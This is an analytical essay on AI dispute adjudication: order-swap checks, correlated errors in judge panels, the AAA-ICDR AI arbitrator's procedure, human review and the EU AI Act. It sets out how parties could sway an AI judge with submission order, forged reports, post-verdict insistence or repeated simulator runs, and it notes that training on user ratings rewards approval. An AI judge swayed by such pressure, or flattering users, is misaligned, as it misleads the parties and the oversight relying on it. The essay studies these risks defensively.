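A platform can run each dispute through the model twice, first with the homeowner's statement first and then with the contractor's first. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 11% of its verdicts. At that rate, a platform that handles 1,000 disputes and sends every case with conflicting verdicts to a human would send 110 cases and issue the other 890 verdicts itself.

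This prevents a party from winning just because the platform pasted its statement first. Some of the 110 conflicts may come from ordinary inconsistency between runs, but a human should decide those cases too.

Comparing verdicts across different orderings of the file doesn't catch errors that don't depend on order. If a forged engineer's report misleads the model, it will do so wherever it appears in the file. If 890 verdicts match and 10% of them are wrong, the platform issues 89 wrong verdicts that the human never sees.

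The swap check is even weaker when the judge is poor. A judge that tossed a coin each time would agree with itself in half of all cases, and half of those verdicts would be wrong. GPT-5 nano's verdicts were close to random, and 42% of them would pass the check. A platform needs to reject such a model before using it, rather than rely on the swap to catch its mistakes case by case.

Reordering the file doesn't remove the advantage of having written second. The parties could remove it by exchanging statements simultaneously and then exchanging replies the same way.

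### Three judges that share their mistakes

Another safeguard is a panel of models that decides by majority vote, and the formula for human judges applies here too. If three models are each wrong in 20% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 10.4% of cases. If they share every error, the majority is still wrong in 20% of cases, and the platform has paid three times as much without improving accuracy.

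Real panels fall somewhere in between. Suppose each of the three models is wrong in 20% of cases. If all three misjudge the same 10% of cases and err independently in the rest, the majority is wrong in about 13% of cases.

In tests by Laddha and colleagues, combining three similar small judges gave very little protection against their individual mistakes. The researchers took the five most accurate models and tried all ten possible panels of three. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Based on its members' individual scores, that panel would have been right about 97% of the time if their errors had been independent. Some of the shared errors may have come from the program that marked the judges' verdicts, which the researchers say can misread unusual formatting.

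A platform can also issue only a panel's unanimous verdicts and send the other cases to a human. With three independent models that are each wrong 20% of the time, 48% of cases go to the human, and only about 1.5% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong. If the models always make the same errors, no case goes to the human, and 20% of the verdicts are wrong. The platform can therefore rely on agreement only if it has already measured how often the models are wrong together. Models from different developers, with different instructions, may share fewer errors, but a false exhibit could still fool all of them.

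The judges should probably vote without conferring. Laddha and colleagues also had panels of three critique one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. Every debating panel they tested was less accurate than its strongest member was alone, by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points in the examples they report. They think a confident judge with the wrong answer persuaded others to abandon the right one. A different form of debate might do better, particularly when judging involves more than checking an answer against a key.

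### Reasons, and an end to the conversation

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) argues that the parties, appeal courts and the public must be able to scrutinize every step of a legal decision. A platform can make this practical by requiring the model to cite a document in the record for each finding. For example, the finding "The homeowner approved the work in writing" should cite her text and its date, so that the contractor, the homeowner and anyone hearing an appeal can look it up.

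The model should also state in its reasons who had to prove what. Linna and Linna point out that a judge must decide even when the evidence is unclear, and that rules on the burden of proof settle such cases. If nothing in the file shows whether "fix whatever's rotten" referred to the joists, the contractor may lose because he is the one claiming the money. A model that ignores the burden of proof might split the $1,500 instead.

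Reasons can't reveal everything that influenced a verdict, as the sympathetic general's appeal showed, but a reader can catch a false citation or a missing document.

After the verdict, the platform should close the conversation so that the model never receives a reply from the homeowner such as "that's wrong, look again". If she has found the later text withdrawing her approval, she can apply to reopen the case, and the contractor can respond. The model should then decide the case in a new run, with both sides' material but without the earlier verdict in the prompt.

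An appeal should go to a person, who should read the record and form a view before seeing the model's decision. That order matters because the appeal is meant to catch errors that the same model would probably repeat if run again.

### The AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator, from consent to award

The AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator puts several of these safeguards into practice. The American Arbitration Association launched it in November 2025 for construction disputes. It now also takes two-party commercial disputes argued only on documents, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page. The association developed it with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, according to its *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reported that the arbitrator learned from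 more than 1,500 construction awards.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both parties to agree to use the tool. In agreeing, they consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human arbitrator then reviews. The claimant pays $2,500, which is more than the $1,500 at stake in the deck dispute. The other party has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the parties' contract provides for that.

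The claimant then has ten business days to submit arguments and evidence, the respondent has ten to answer, and the claimant has ten more to reply. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only these submissions. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources, and the parties can correct or comment on the summaries.

The AI also selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster. The arbitrator must disclose any interest in the outcome or relationship with a party. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes the arbitrator and the AI appoints another.

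Next, the AI drafts a list of the key issues, which the arbitrator can edit. After the AI analyses each issue and the arbitrator gives feedback, the AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, change or rewrite any part before signing. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. For ten business days after that, either party may ask for corrections to clerical or arithmetical errors, but the arbitrator can't reconsider the decision. A court can enter judgment on the award, unless the parties agreed at the start that it would only be advisory.

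The tool handles only claims for money and doesn't offer binding arbitration in California, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026.

There is little evidence of how well the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator works. As of March 2026, it had not produced an award, partly because both parties have to consent, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. But its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed very similar figures to "early testing" in October 2025, before the launch, so they can't have originated in real cases. The figures also measure only speed and cost, not whether the awards were right.

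### Which pressures the procedure blocks

The procedure handles insistence from the parties well. A losing party has nobody to argue with, because the arbitrator can't revisit the decision and the AI never announces a verdict. The closed record also prevents the parties from appealing privately to the model, and neither party is its user.

A construction company can't choose the arbitrator, so the arbitrator has less reason to please it to win repeat business. But the rules don't limit how many arbitrators a party may object to, which leaves some room to search for a friendlier one. If past arbitrators favored companies that kept coming back, a model trained on their awards could also have learned that bias.

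The rules offer much less protection against false authority. They don't require anyone to check a party's credentials, for example by calling the licensing board, and without live witnesses the homeowner can't question the contractor's engineer. An arbitrator who knows construction may still spot a poor report. The rules also give the claimant the final submission on the claim, and they don't mention running the case with the parties' submissions in both orders.

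The parties might also exert pressure through their comments on the summaries, which go to the human arbitrator. The rules don't specify whether the other side can see and answer these comments. The restriction to the submitted record should keep out new arguments if the arbitrator enforces it.

A party can also rehearse its case with the Resolution Simulator, a separate American Arbitration Association product that gives a non-binding decision from one party's submission. The association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* describes it as a tool for planning and preparing settlements, but Quinn Emanuel says it uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI arbitrator. A contractor could run several versions of his case through it and file the most successful. This differs from the long-standing practice of rehearsing before a mock judge, who doesn't reason the same way as the real one.

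The duty to disclose interests and the parties' right to object apply to the human arbitrator, but the rules contain no equivalent for the companies that built the AI. A firm in a dispute with McKinsey, one of those companies, would have to rely on refusing consent. User ratings could also become a problem. Since July 2026, users have been able to give the platform's AI assistant a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the association says helps it improve the responses. If the association ever used such ratings to train the model that drafts awards, it would be training that model on users' approval.

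### Whether the human reviewer is a real check

Formally, the arbitrator has full control, with access to the record and the power to rewrite everything. The arbitrator must also respond to the analysis of each issue before the draft award appears, which is better than only signing a finished document. The association trains arbitrators to review AI-generated analysis and holds them responsible for catching its mistakes.

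The design still makes it easy for the arbitrator to agree with the AI, because the arbitrator reads the AI's version of the issues before writing anything and has a short deadline. An arbitrator who worked through the whole file from scratch would use up much of the time that the tool is supposed to save. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) suggested that having a human in the loop may give parties the confidence to try the tool, but a reviewer can do that without catching many errors.

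The safeguards also depend on the software working correctly. According to the American Arbitration Association's notes, the July release fixed a fault that let arbitrators move on to the amount of the award before completing the required feedback on key issues, and another that let the system use an unfinished issue analysis. The notes also list faults that remained, including a page that may wrongly show that the claimant submitted no position statement. An arbitrator who relied on that page could overlook the claimant's whole case.

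The parties can't check how much the arbitrator contributed. They never see the issue analysis or the draft award, so they can't compare the draft with the final version, and they agree not to call the arbitrator to testify in court. After the Canadian court set aside an award for overreliance on AI, Law360 asked how anyone could detect such reliance in an award without obvious blunders such as invented cases. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* warns that a losing party might claim the tribunal exceeded its powers by using AI, or resist enforcement under the New York Convention, the main treaty on foreign arbitral awards. The parties' consent to the tool makes it harder to claim that the tribunal exceeded its powers, but they also agreed to a human review, and a signature alone doesn't prove that one took place.

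The arbitrator can be a real check, but no public evidence shows how often that happens. The association could find out by giving arbitrators some drafts with deliberate errors and counting how many they catch. It could also have a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's work. How often arbitrators change the winner would also be informative, although a low rate could mean either good drafts or careless review.

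### What the EU AI Act requires

European law treats AI that helps decide disputes as potentially high-risk. Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira (2025) explain in *Clashing Frameworks* that the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers adjudication in court and alternative dispute resolution that has legal effects for the parties, including binding arbitration. The Act can apply to an American provider if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

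A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant threat to people's rights, for example because it doesn't materially affect the decision. The exceptions cover narrow procedural tasks such as classifying documents, improving language that a person has written, checking for departures from earlier decisions, and preparatory work such as indexing. A tool that drafts an award, including the reasons and damages, would be unlikely to qualify, even if a human signs it. It is less clear whether a tool that summarises the parties' claims would qualify, because a summary can influence how the arbitrator sees the case.

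The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test the data behind it, document how it works, keep automatic logs and register it with the European Commission. An organisation that uses the system professionally must monitor it, report serious risks and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The logs could help a court find out what an arbitrator changed, which is difficult under the AAA-ICDR's rules.

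These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category until December 2027 at the latest.

Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira would wholly or partly exempt commercial arbitration because the Act's rigid requirements clash with the parties' freedom to design their own procedure and keep it confidential. Their case is strongest for two companies with good lawyers and much weaker for a homeowner who accepted AI arbitration in the small print of a contract for a deck.

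The Act may not cover her if she and the contractor ask a general chatbot who is right. It classifies a system by the purpose its provider states in documents and advertising, and a general chatbot may have no stated purpose of deciding disputes. The duties for professional users don't apply either, because she is using the chatbot for a personal matter. She would then be relying on the model most exposed to pressure from whoever is typing, without a closed record, a second run or an arbitrator to read the file.
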